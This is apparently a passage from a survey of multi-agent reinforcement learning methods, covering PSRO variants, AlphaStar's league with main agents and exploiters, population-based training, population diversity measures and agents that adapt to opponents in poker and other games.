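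Global PSRO, the researchers' own method, picks new policies by their effect on the population. It trains several candidates, one against a standard mixture and the others against random ones. For each candidate, it estimates how exploitable the population would be if that candidate joined. It keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the attacker trained during the evaluation. In smaller games, picking a candidate at random instead was one of the two changes that hurt performance most. Global PSRO's advantage depends on the game being large. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, ordinary PSRO with a Nash solver was slightly better.

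### Self-play PSRO

PSRO and anytime PSRO normally add deterministic policies, but some equilibria mix many of them. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 51 options arranged in a circle, each option beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with the rest. The only equilibrium plays all 51 equally often, so the population has to include all 51 deterministic policies. Adding a single policy that randomises evenly over the options would reach the equilibrium in one round.

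Finding the ideal policy to add is as hard as solving the game, but a rough approximation may be good enough. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds two policies to each population in every round. One is the usual best response. The other is the average play of an extra learner over the round. This learner trains against the attacker while the attacker trains against a mixture that includes the learner, so both keep adapting and the learner passes through many different strategies. To turn its average play into one policy, the researchers stored up to 2 million samples of the learner's moves and trained a network to reproduce them, which is a small-scale use of distillation.

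In Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, a small version of Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors, self-play PSRO had much lower exploitability than the other two methods in the early rounds. Part of the gain disappeared when McAleer and colleagues added the learner's final policy instead of its average. They also found that after five rounds of repeated rock-paper-scissors, the averaged policies had considerably more weight than the ordinary best responses. Most of these games are tiny, though, and the version of Leduc poker has only 9,457 states.

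The extra learner reuses the attacker's training matches, so self-play PSRO needs more computing but no more games. Its main weakness is that later in training it tends to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO. Finding good weights for a mixture is harder when one of its policies keeps changing. McAleer and colleagues dealt with this by switching to anytime PSRO after some rounds, but they had no principled rule for when to switch.

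### More players and general-sum games

The table grows exponentially with the number of players, as it does for α-Rank. With three players and 100 policies each, it has a million entries. Nash equilibria are also hard to compute outside two-player zero-sum games.

The anytime methods also depend on the game being two-player and zero-sum. In such a game, an attacker that maximises its own payoff also minimises the defender's, so training an attacker is a way to find the defender's worst case. But in a general-sum game, the attacker's best reply may be good for both players. Zhang and colleagues say Global PSRO doesn't easily extend to general-sum games because those games lack this structure.

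The most serious problem is that a game may have several equilibria, and agents from different equilibria may score badly together. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each scores 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and 0 otherwise. If PSRO starts with "keep left", the best response is also "keep left", so the search ends at once with the population at an exact equilibrium. But an agent from that population will score 0 with an agent from another run that started with "keep right".

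Lanctot and colleagues measured this kind of failure in laser tag, a grid game in which two agents score points by hitting each other with beams. They trained pairs of independent learners several times from different random seeds, then matched agents from different runs. On three maps, the agents' average reward was 34.2%, 62.5% and 71.7% lower than against their own training partners. For agents trained with the ten-level hierarchy, the drops were 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%. On the third map, five levels did almost as well as ten. In a game where the agents mostly gathered apples and had little need to coordinate, even the independent learners lost almost nothing. A mixture of opponents seems to help most where success depends on the other agent's habits.

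Another approach, Joint PSRO, changes the kind of equilibrium. Like deviation ratings, it uses correlated equilibria, which rely on a mediator's draw. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) reports that the method converged rapidly in three-player Kuhn poker and found the highest-value outcome in Sheriff, a two-player negotiation game. These experiments used exact best responses and exact payoffs, so the method may do worse with trained policies. The agents also need a shared draw to coordinate on. A developer who controls all the players can supply one, but an agent playing against strangers usually won't have it.

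## League training and the agents built to find weaknesses

PSRO trains every new policy to beat the current mixture, whereas league training gives agents different roles. Main agents train to beat everyone, while exploiters train to find weaknesses, either in the main agents or in the whole population. DeepMind developed this method for AlphaStar and described it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019). Later leagues have largely copied or adapted this design.

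In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units and buildings. Players see enemy units only when their own units are nearby, so they must scout to find out what the opponent is planning. An agent has about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions per game. Strategies also beat one another in cycles, and DeepMind found that even fictitious play didn't produce strong agents.

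DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player improve by playing particular strategies the player asks for. The friends only need to be good at exposing the player's flaws.

### The three roles

AlphaStar's league had 12 agents in training at once, with a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. All started from a network trained to imitate human players, which Vinyals and colleagues call the supervised agent. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league.

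| Role | Opponents | When it adds a copy | When it resets to the supervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past copies in the league; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | every 2 billion steps | never |
| Main exploiter | current main agents, or their past copies while it is still too weak | on beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | after every copy |
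| League exploiter | all past copies in the league | on beating every one of them in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | after a copy, with 25% probability |

If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to face, it uses the 15% for self-play instead. Each agent processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours.

Resetting exploiters pushes them to look for new weaknesses. Once a main exploiter has found a way to beat the main agents, its frozen copy stays in the league for the main agents to practise against. The exploiter then starts again from human-like play and may find a different weakness. Exploiters' strategies don't have to be sound. A league exploiter may find one that no agent in the league can beat, even though a simple counter exists.

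Nine of the 12 agents were exploiters, which DeepMind never intended to deploy. Each agent had the same amount of hardware, so the exploiters used three-quarters of the training compute.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Ordinary fictitious play wastes many games on old opponents that lose almost every time. AlphaStar's league used prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), in which agent A meets opponent B with probability

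*f*(*x*<sub>B</sub>) / Σ<sub>C</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>C</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>B</sub> is A's current win rate against B, and the sum covers all candidate opponents. The default weight is *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>, which favours the opponents that A beats least often, more strongly as *p* increases. The alternative is *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents of about A's own strength. Main exploiters use it against past copies, and struggling main agents use it too, because an agent that loses every game learns little.

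Suppose A has three possible opponents and beats them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With *p* = 2, the default weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The alternative weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16. Dividing by their totals gives these shares of A's games:

| A's win rate | Uniform | (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> | *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

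The difference from uniform sampling is largest when a weakness is rare. Suppose A beats 99 of the 100 opponents in a league 95% of the time, but loses to the last one 90% of the time. Under uniform sampling, A meets that last opponent in 1% of its games, and learning to beat it as reliably as the others would raise A's average win rate by less than one percentage point. With the default weight and *p* = 2, A meets it in 77% of its games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average.

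PFSP needs only A's own results, so nobody has to compute an equilibrium. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) contrasts it with PSRO on this point, since under PFSP the main agent has to beat everyone in the population, not only the policies a game-theoretic solver selects. PFSP has no guarantee like double oracle's. It is also sensitive to copies, because ten near-identical opponents together get ten times the weight of one. Developers still use it, for example in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026).

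### What human games contributed

A league can only select among strategies its agents discover, and new strategies are hard to discover in StarCraft. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse if it starts building aircraft, because it hasn't yet learned to use them. Trial and error is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed before the change improved its results.

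Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained the supervised agent on 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of human players. The agent learned to predict the players' actions. In most cases it also received a summary of the player's strategy in that game, including the build order (the first 20 units and buildings). The researchers then fine-tuned the agent on 16,000 wins by particularly strong players.

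Human data continued to shape the agents during reinforcement learning. A KL divergence penalty discouraged them from straying far from the supervised agent's action probabilities. Main agents also received rewards for following a strategy sampled from a human game. For the build order, the reward depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's order into the target order. Each of these rewards was active only a quarter of the time, and in some games the agent received no target and chose its own strategy. DeepMind also gave AlphaStar no target when it played against people.

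To test these components, the researchers ran shorter experiments on one map, using only Protoss and no exploiters. They rated the agents on an Elo scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised agent | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1400 |
| The same, with the penalty and strategy rewards | 1540 |

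Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's own "Very Easy" bot, which scored 418. A good starting point was not enough, since reinforcement learning without the penalty added only 84 points to imitation, and the penalty added another 380. AlphaStar's success is therefore evidence for league training combined with a large amount of human data, and doesn't show that a league could have discovered StarCraft strategy by itself.

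### Results and ablations

The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players, counting the frozen copies. Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's TPU chips and played 16,000 matches at once. DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the official game server, with a human-like camera view and a limit on how fast it could act. The three main agents reached Grandmaster, the game's top tier, and placed above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The supervised agent placed above 84%.

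Vinyals and colleagues also counted three-way cycles with a win rate of at least 70% at each step. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

The short experiments also compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, as a measure of forgetting.

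| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| PFSP only | 1273 | 70% |
| Uniform fictitious play | 1143 | 69% |

Self-play reached almost as high an Elo as the combination. Its weakness appears only in the last column, which shows that some past version typically beat the self-play agent more often than not. Playing only past opponents largely prevented this forgetting but produced much weaker agents. The combination avoided both the forgetting and the loss of strength.

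Another comparison added exploiters. The Elo ratings are for the main agents. Relative population performance covers the whole league and is expressed here as a win rate, so two equally good leagues would score 50%.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

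Both types of exploiter helped, but adding them also meant training more agents. The comparison doesn't include a league that used the same extra compute to train more main agents, so some of the gain may have come from scale.

In the full league, main exploiters became less successful over time, while main agents improved against 17 specialised strategies kept out of training. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. The results against the held-out strategies are better evidence, because later replications suggest that the exploiters may simply have been weak attackers.

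### One network or several

The Battle.net games didn't show whether people could learn to beat AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues write that the matches "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Opponents didn't know whom they were facing, and the final agents played only 30 games per race.

DeepMind's first *AlphaStar* report (January 2019) describes an earlier version that had some protection against repeated play. Its league ran for 14 days with Protoss only, and each agent had its own objective. One might train to beat a single rival, and another to beat many opponents while building more of a particular unit. DeepMind drew agents from the league's Nash mixture without replacement, so a professional faced a different agent in each game of a series. AlphaStar beat both Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0.

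These results are therefore evidence about a mixture of agents. MaNa couldn't count on a weakness he noticed in one game being there in the next. He won a later exhibition match against a single prototype, but it had trained for only seven days and had to control a camera, so its loss is weak evidence of the mixture's value.

The October version relied on one network for each race to provide the variety that had previously come from several agents, and it didn't always succeed. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, examined AlphaStar's published games and found that its Zerg agent built only four unit types in matches against other Zerg players. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with gun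 towers. They think AlphaStar was vulnerable because it rarely scouted effectively.

### Smaller leagues and weak exploiters

Han and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, tried to reproduce the league with far less computing power. They trained only Zerg agents on one map, and their system processed training data about 30 times more slowly than AlphaStar's. In several attempts with one main agent and four exploiters, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days.

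Resetting exploiters to the supervised agent was part of the problem. At the original number of steps, a single exploiter period would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up with a main agent that never reset, and the gap widened as training went on.

Han and colleagues therefore added new kinds of exploiter. Specific exploiters start from networks fine-tuned on human games with a particular unit or strategy, such as an attack with workers. Evolutionary exploiters continue from the past exploiter that does best against the main agent. Adaptive evolutionary exploiters continue from a past exploiter that wins 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent, preferably close to 50%. This gives the main agent opponents near its level and allows several strategies to develop in parallel.

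In one-week comparisons, these changes made the main agent clearly stronger but barely improved the league as a whole. Han and colleagues greatly improved both by adding a penalty for straying from a copy of the main agent saved about 12 hours earlier. Their supervised agent was weaker than AlphaStar's, and they believe that staying close to it had held the main agent back. A penalty for straying from an imitation of human play probably helps only if the imitation is good enough.

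The final agent, TStarBot-X, trained for 57 days with eight exploiters and six hand-written rules, such as building air defences after seeing enemy aircraft. It won 35 of 36 games against Master and Grandmaster players, although it played without AlphaStar's camera restriction. *SCC* (2021) reports wins over Grandmasters and top professionals with an order of magnitude less compute than AlphaStar. However, Huang and colleagues note that its agent had no limit on its action rate.

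Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, built their own version of AlphaStar's league for Protoss and likewise found that the exploiters became less effective later in training. They suspected that searching the whole space of strategies had become too hard, so they gave most exploiters a fixed build order to follow until the next reset. Some exploiters started from the current main agent and refined a build order that often won for that agent. Others started from the supervised agent and practised a build order that the main agent executed poorly. The researchers also trained all agents to predict the opponent's strategy and rewarded them for scouting that improved the prediction.

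They called the result ROA-Star and compared it with their AlphaStar replica after each had trained for ten days on the same hardware. The main agent from each league played every agent in both leagues.

| | AlphaStar replica | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate against any opponent | 1% | 44% |

At least one opponent beat the replica almost every time, despite its respectable average. A shorter test, which matched only main agents after five days, measured the two changes separately and together. The worst win rate was 6% for the replica, 21% with the new exploiters alone, 19% with opponent prediction and scouting alone, and 50% with both. Better exploiters therefore explain only part of the improvement. Practice against a strategy doesn't help much unless the agent can also recognize when it is facing that strategy.

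Huang and colleagues then tested repeated play by having three professionals each play 20 games against ROA-Star, in two sessions a week apart. The players could study replays during the breaks. ROA-Star won 32 of the 60 games, and the researchers consider it robust because no player found a strategy that kept winning. But the players did learn to play better against it. ROA-Star led all three early on and finished 10–10 against two of them, so it must have lost more games than it won against those two after its early lead.

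### Cheaper exploiters

An exploiter's training is slow partly because it learns only at the end of a game whether it has won. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use the main agent's own evaluation to provide feedback earlier. The main agent is frozen while the exploiter trains against it, and its network already estimates how much reward it can expect in any situation. Because the game is zero-sum, the exploiter can use the negative of that estimate as a reward. Until the game ends, each of its moves earns

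*R* − *αγ* max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*)

*R* is the ordinary reward, *s*′ is the situation the main agent faces next, and *Q* is its estimate of the future reward from action *a*. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1, and *α* sets how much the estimate counts. Bairamian and colleagues also shift the extra term so that it is never positive, because otherwise the exploiter might prolong games to collect more of it.

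The main agent's estimate can be wrong, which is a particular problem for an exploiter. If the main agent overrates a losing position, the extra term discourages the exploiter from steering towards that weakness. A small *α* reduces this effect because the actual result still dominates. In Connect 4, where the opponent evaluated positions by looking only three moves ahead, an agent that learned from the evaluation alone failed, while one that gave it a weight of 0.01 learned faster than an ordinary agent.

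The largest test used *For Honor*, a commercial fighting game, and trained one main agent and one exploiter at a time. An exploiter counted as converged when it beat the main agent in 85% of duels, and a new one could start once there was a new main agent to exploit. The method produced 11 converged exploiters in 24 hours in each of three runs. Bairamian and colleagues also tried rewarding exploiters for landing hits or penalizing them for taking hits, but this produced nine converged exploiters at best, and ordinary exploiters did even worse.

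The researchers then matched the best main agent from each league against the others over 1,000 duels. The agent trained with minimax exploiters won 80% of its duels against the ordinary league's agent and at least 66% against each of the others. The league whose exploiters avoided hits produced more exploiters than the ordinary league, but its main agent won only 33% of its duels against the ordinary league's agent. The number of exploiters is evidently a poor guide to what a main agent learns from them.

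### Opponents from outside the league

Exploiters look for weaknesses that other league members can exploit, which may not be the ones that outside opponents will find. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens and varied how often they faced fixed outside opponents instead of copies of themselves. The agents that regularly faced outside opponents in training were the hardest to beat for all four outsiders tested: a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models. But in a playoff among 20 trained agents, they finished 17.7th on average.

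Anyone choosing the strongest agent from the internal results would have rejected the recipe that did best against outside opponents. AlphaStar's developers faced a similar problem because its real opponents would be people. They used human data partly to make it robust against the way people were likely to play.

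## How a population is kept varied

A league keeps some variety by giving its agents different roles, and AlphaStar's developers added more by using human data and resetting exploiters. Agents with the same role tend to become alike because they train for the same reward against the same opponents, so what works for one usually works for the others. Many developers also copy their best agents over their worst, which makes the population converge faster.

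### Population-based training

The standard method of copying is population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). They wanted to tune hyperparameters, the settings of the training process that a developer normally has to choose in advance. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. One version of the method works like this:

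1. **Train in parallel.** The agents start with different random weights and settings, and each trains on its own.
2. **Compare.** After a few million steps, the algorithm ranks the agents by their recent scores.
3. **Copy.** Each agent in the bottom 20% discards its own network and takes over the weights and settings of a random agent from the top 20%.
4. **Perturb.** The algorithm multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

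Because the settings can change many times, the method produces a schedule of values rather than a single good one. With 80 agents on four Atari games, the best agent's average score was 181% of human performance, compared with 147% for the same number of agents with random settings and no copying.

Jaderberg and colleagues also drew family trees for an Atari population and a population of image generators. In both, all the final networks descended from a single initial one. Copying can eliminate an original lineage but can't create one, so this outcome is expected in the long run, even without selection. If 30 agents copied one another at random, they would all share an ancestor after an average of 841 copies, or about 28 per agent. Choosing the better agent each time makes this happen sooner. The descendants differ because they keep training with different settings, but each copy starts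 out playing exactly like its parent.

Copying works least well in small populations. On the Atari game Amidar, it lowered the score from 1,742 to 1,511 with ten agents but raised it from 2,055 to 3,018 with 80. The researchers found that 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent gains.

Copying also favours quick improvements. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training, but an agent that lowers it early may score better in the short term and get copied. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives this greediness as the reason population-based training can do worse than a good hand-tuned schedule.

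One simple way to keep a population varied is to include some agents that never change. In *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024) trained five agents for a team game with bombs, alongside three hand-written bots meant to stop the learners from forgetting basic skills. All five learners started as copies of one trained agent, and a learner that won less than 45% of its games could be replaced by one of the other four. The resulting agent won 96% and 88% of its games against two leading learned agents from a 2018 competition, but lost most games against agents that search ahead. Huynh and colleagues didn't test a population without the bots, so it's unclear how much the bots helped.

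### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known use of population-based training in a competitive game. The researchers trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag on randomly generated maps in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent played about 450,000 games, more than four years of continuous play.

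An agent takes 4,500 actions per game, and agents that were rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal reward, a list of points for 13 events such as picking up a flag or being tagged by an opponent. They chose in advance which events to reward and which to penalize, but set the initial amounts at random. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to collect its internal reward. Population-based training selected agents, along with their rewards, by how likely they were to win. An agent that earned too much for picking up flags would tend to lose matches and be overwritten. Over time, the reward for picking up the flag shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

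For each match, the system picked one agent at random and drew the other three players with weights of

e<sup>−18(*P* − 0.5)²</sup>

where *P* is the first agent's estimated chance of beating the candidate. An equally strong candidate has a weight of 1, and one that the agent beats five times out of six has a weight of 0.14. The draw supplied both teammates and opponents, so agents had to cooperate with different partners.

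The system also regularly compared each agent with another chosen at random. If the agent's estimated chance of winning was below 70%, the losing agent copied the other's network, internal rewards and settings. Evenly matched agents also met this condition. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, and the agent had to play 1,000 games before it could change again.

In a tournament with 40 human players, teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. The agents had faster reactions and better aim, but they still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced their accuracy to human levels. Two professional game testers practised against a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on a single complex map, the testers could win consistently because they had learned the agents' preferred routes and avoided them. When the map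 changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time, evidently because the agents' habits were much harder to exploit.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared simpler versions of the agent in a test without opponents, in which two copies of an agent collected as many flags as possible.

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, with the game's standard points as reward | 9 |
| Population, with the standard points | 14 |
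| Population, with evolved internal rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works on two timescales | 37 |

Training agents in a population instead of through self-play helped, and so did evolving the rewards. But population training also tuned the agents' settings automatically, so varied partners may explain only part of its benefit. The researchers list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as a limitation.

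### Rewarding unusual results

Developers can also make variety part of the training objective. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, trained each new policy to maximise its payoff plus a bonus for making the population's payoff table more diverse. To measure diversity, they imagine drawing a random group of policies in a way that makes similar policies unlikely to appear together. The probability of each group is proportional to a determinant, which is close to zero if two policies get almost the same results against everyone. Diversity is the expected size of the group:

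*D* = tr(*I* − (*MM*<sup>T</sup> + *I*)<sup>−1</sup>) = Σ *λ*/(1 + *λ*)

*M* is the payoff table, *M*<sup>T</sup> is *M* with its rows and columns swapped, *I* is the identity matrix, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the *λ*s are the eigenvalues of *MM*<sup>T</sup>. For three policies in a symmetric zero-sum game, the formula simplifies to 2*s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the sum of the squares of the three pairwise results.

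In rock-paper-scissors, all three results are 1 or −1, so *s* = 3 and *D* = 1.5. Another population might contain three near-copies of rock. One always plays rock, one plays paper 10% of the time, and one plays scissors 10% of the time.

| | Always rock | 10% paper | 10% scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always rock** | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| **10% paper** | 0.10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| **10% scissors** | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0 |

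Here *s* = 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0289 = 0.0489, so *D* is only about 0.09. The formula separates the cycle from the near-copies.

*D* doesn't distinguish useful variety from useless variety, though. Suppose A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. The three results are again 1 or −1, so *D* is 1.5, the same as for the cycle, even though a player who has A doesn't need B or C. Adding a second copy of rock to the cycle raises *D* to 1.67.

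Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to exclude agents that "lose in new and surprising ways". Their measure, effective diversity, counts only policies in the Nash mixture:

*d* = Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub> max(*M*<sub>*ij*</sub>, 0)

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of policy *i* in the mixture. If one policy beats all the others, it has all the weight and *d* is zero.

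| Population | *D* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of rock | 0.09 | 0 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| A beats B and C, B beats C | 1.5 | 0 |

The drawback of *d* is that it ignores weak policies that might become useful later. Perez Nieves and colleagues argue that such policies can lead to stronger ones.

### Rectified Nash and a game that defeats it

To increase effective diversity, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed rectified Nash, a method in which each policy in the Nash mixture trains only against the policies it beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock would train against scissors and get better at what it already does well. If it trained against paper, it would become more like scissors, and the population would become more uniform. In Colonel Blotto and a continuous version of that game, rectified Nash produced stronger populations than PSRO with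 a Nash or uniform solver for the same amount of training. However, the researchers warn that the method can fill a population with narrow specialists, each of which exploits one particular opponent.

It can also miss a policy that beats all the others. Perez Nieves and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option that beats each of the other three by 2/5 of a point. Once the population contains rock, paper and scissors, rock trains only against rock and scissors. Against an even mix of those two, rock averages 1/2 and the fourth option 2/5, so the best response is rock again. Training paper likewise produces paper, and training scissors produces scissors, so the search stops. Ordinary PSRO with a Nash solver trains against an even mix of all three, where the fourth option averages 2/5 and the others average 0. It therefore finds the fourth option, and in this game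 its population ends up less exploitable than the one produced by the method for increasing diversity.

### Evidence on exploitability

The determinant bonus has a better record. Perez Nieves and colleagues tested it on payoff tables from 28 games, and exploitability fell close to zero in almost all of them. Their method never did worse than the existing versions of PSRO and often did better. On a table of 888 AlphaStar policies, it needed fewer than 50 policies to reach the lowest exploitability, while the other methods levelled off. The researchers think the other methods kept rediscovering strategies already in the population.

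The payoff table fully defined the game in these tests, so the algorithm only had to find good mixtures of existing policies, which is much easier than training a new StarCraft agent. The results show that the bonus helps to choose among known strategies, but they are weaker evidence that it helps neural networks discover new ones.

There is also a theoretical objection to the usual measures of varied results, including *D* and *d*. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, Yao and colleagues found in 2023 that these measures aren't properly connected to how close a population is to equilibrium. Yao and colleagues instead reward a new policy for being far from anything the population can already play by mixing its policies. The larger the set of possible mixtures, the less exploitable the best of them can be. Global PSRO, which did best in the Goofspiel comparison, needs no diversity measure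 because it chooses new policies by their effect on exploitability.

### Rewarding different behaviour

Other methods compare what agents do instead of how their matches end. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) uses both kinds of comparison and notes that researchers have no consistent definition of diversity. Its behavioural measure is based on how often two policies reach the same situations and take the same actions there. The measure doesn't require a payoff table, but it can reward differences that don't affect results. For example, two players who always choose rock, one immediately and one after a long pause, behave differently but lose to paper equally often.

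Quality-diversity methods keep agents with different behaviours instead of letting the strongest agent replace all the others. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in 2015, the developer chooses a few features of behaviour, such as how aggressively an agent plays and how long its games last. These features divide an archive into cells, and each cell holds the best agent found so far with that combination of features. The algorithm repeatedly picks an agent from the archive and tests a slightly changed copy. The copy enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it's better than the agent already there. A slow, defensive agent can therefore stay in the archive even if every aggressive agent is stronger.

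The developer has to guess which features matter, and Perez Nieves and colleagues object that such hand-made measures are hard to analyse in theory. The archive also grows quickly as features are added. With ten levels per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. In a competitive game, an agent's score depends on its opponents, so the best agent in a cell may no longer be the best once the opponents change.

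### Different attitudes to risk

In *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave each agent a different attitude to risk instead of measuring diversity during training. During reinforcement learning, an agent compares what happens with what it expected. Their method multiplies good surprises, where the result is better than expected, by *τ* and bad surprises by 1 − *τ*. At *τ* = 0.5 the agent learns normally. At 0.9, good surprises count nine times as much as bad ones, so the agent takes more risks, and at 0.1 the reverse is true.

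Each population had five agents, with initial risk levels (*τ*) from 0.1 to 0.9. During population-based training, a weak agent copied a stronger one's network and risk level, then shifted the risk level by up to 0.2. Different risk levels produced visibly different play. In a sumo game between simulated four-legged robots, a risk-seeking agent kept attacking, while a cautious one spread its legs and held its ground.

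The best agent from this method played the best agent from an ordinary population and won 56% of its games in a simple volleyball game and 63% in sumo. Against an agent trained by plain self-play, it won 64% in volleyball and 67% in sumo. Each figure comes from 200 games between the best of three training runs per method, so a result like 56% could partly be luck.

Jiang and colleagues also plotted the situations that each population's agents reached when playing against themselves. The populations trained with two rival methods, DvD and MEP, showed no sign of diversity, although both methods explicitly reward agents for acting differently. In volleyball, DvD's best agent still beat the best agents of all five other methods, including the risk-based one by 52% to 48%, while MEP's lost to all five. A population's apparent variety was therefore a poor guide to the strength of its best agent.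 The test didn't measure how well each population as a whole would hold up against an opponent trained to beat it, which is where variety should matter most.

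## Agents that learn to adapt, and training rules found by search

Training against a varied population can also teach an agent to change its strategy during a match. This is one kind of meta-learning, or learning how to learn, because the agent learns to work out what its opponent is doing. Another kind uses search to improve the training procedure itself, such as the rule for choosing opponents.

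### Working out who the opponent is

Suppose an agent plays several rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of three opponents, drawn at random. One favours rock, one paper and one scissors, and each plays its favourite move 60% of the time and each other move 20% of the time. An agent without memory averages a score of zero whatever it plays, because the pool plays all three moves equally often. An agent with memory can do better by using the opponent's moves to infer which opponent it faces. Each time it sees a move, it triples its odds that it faces the opponent that favours that move, because that opponent plays it three times as often as the others do.

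| Opponent's moves so far | Chance that it favours rock, paper, scissors | Best reply | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33%, 33%, 33% | any | 0 |
| rock | 60%, 20%, 20% | paper | 0.16 |
| rock, scissors | 43%, 14%, 43% | rock | 0.11 |
| rock, scissors, rock | 69%, 8%, 23% | paper | 0.18 |
| rock, scissors, rock, rock | 87%, 3%, 10% | paper | 0.31 |

An agent that knew from the start that it was facing the rock player would earn 0.40 per round.

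Developers don't have to program these calculations. They give the network the match history as input and draw a new opponent for each match, and reinforcement learning rewards any use of the history that raises the score. This is called in-context learning because the network adapts during a match without changing its weights. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes a more explicit version. In each round, a language model reads the history and picks the opponent's likely strategy from a list. The agent then simulates its own possible strategies against that strategy and plays the one that does best.

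Unlike the even mixture, an agent that adapts is exploitable. An opponent that knows the rule in the table can predict the agent's move and beat it whenever the agent has a single best reply.

### Exploiting weak poker players

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an adaptive poker agent. They added a network to the design of AlphaHoldem, an earlier agent that does not use any previous hands. The network takes as input the earlier hands against the same opponent, condenses each into a list of numbers, and then processes them together to detect patterns across hands.

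For Leduc poker, the agent trained against three groups of opponents. A league of five highly rated checkpoints provided strong opposition. Eight hand-written players had obvious flaws, such as a "maniac" that raises 95% of the time and a "calling station" that always calls. A store of 25 older checkpoints added less predictable weaknesses. These checkpoints also read past hands, so they adapted to the agent during play.

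The researchers tested the agent against the eight flawed players and 12 new ones. The table gives average winnings per hand in big blinds, poker's standard unit of betting. The last row shows the average winnings of a perfect best response to each player.

| | Familiar players | New players |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem, past hands hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 |
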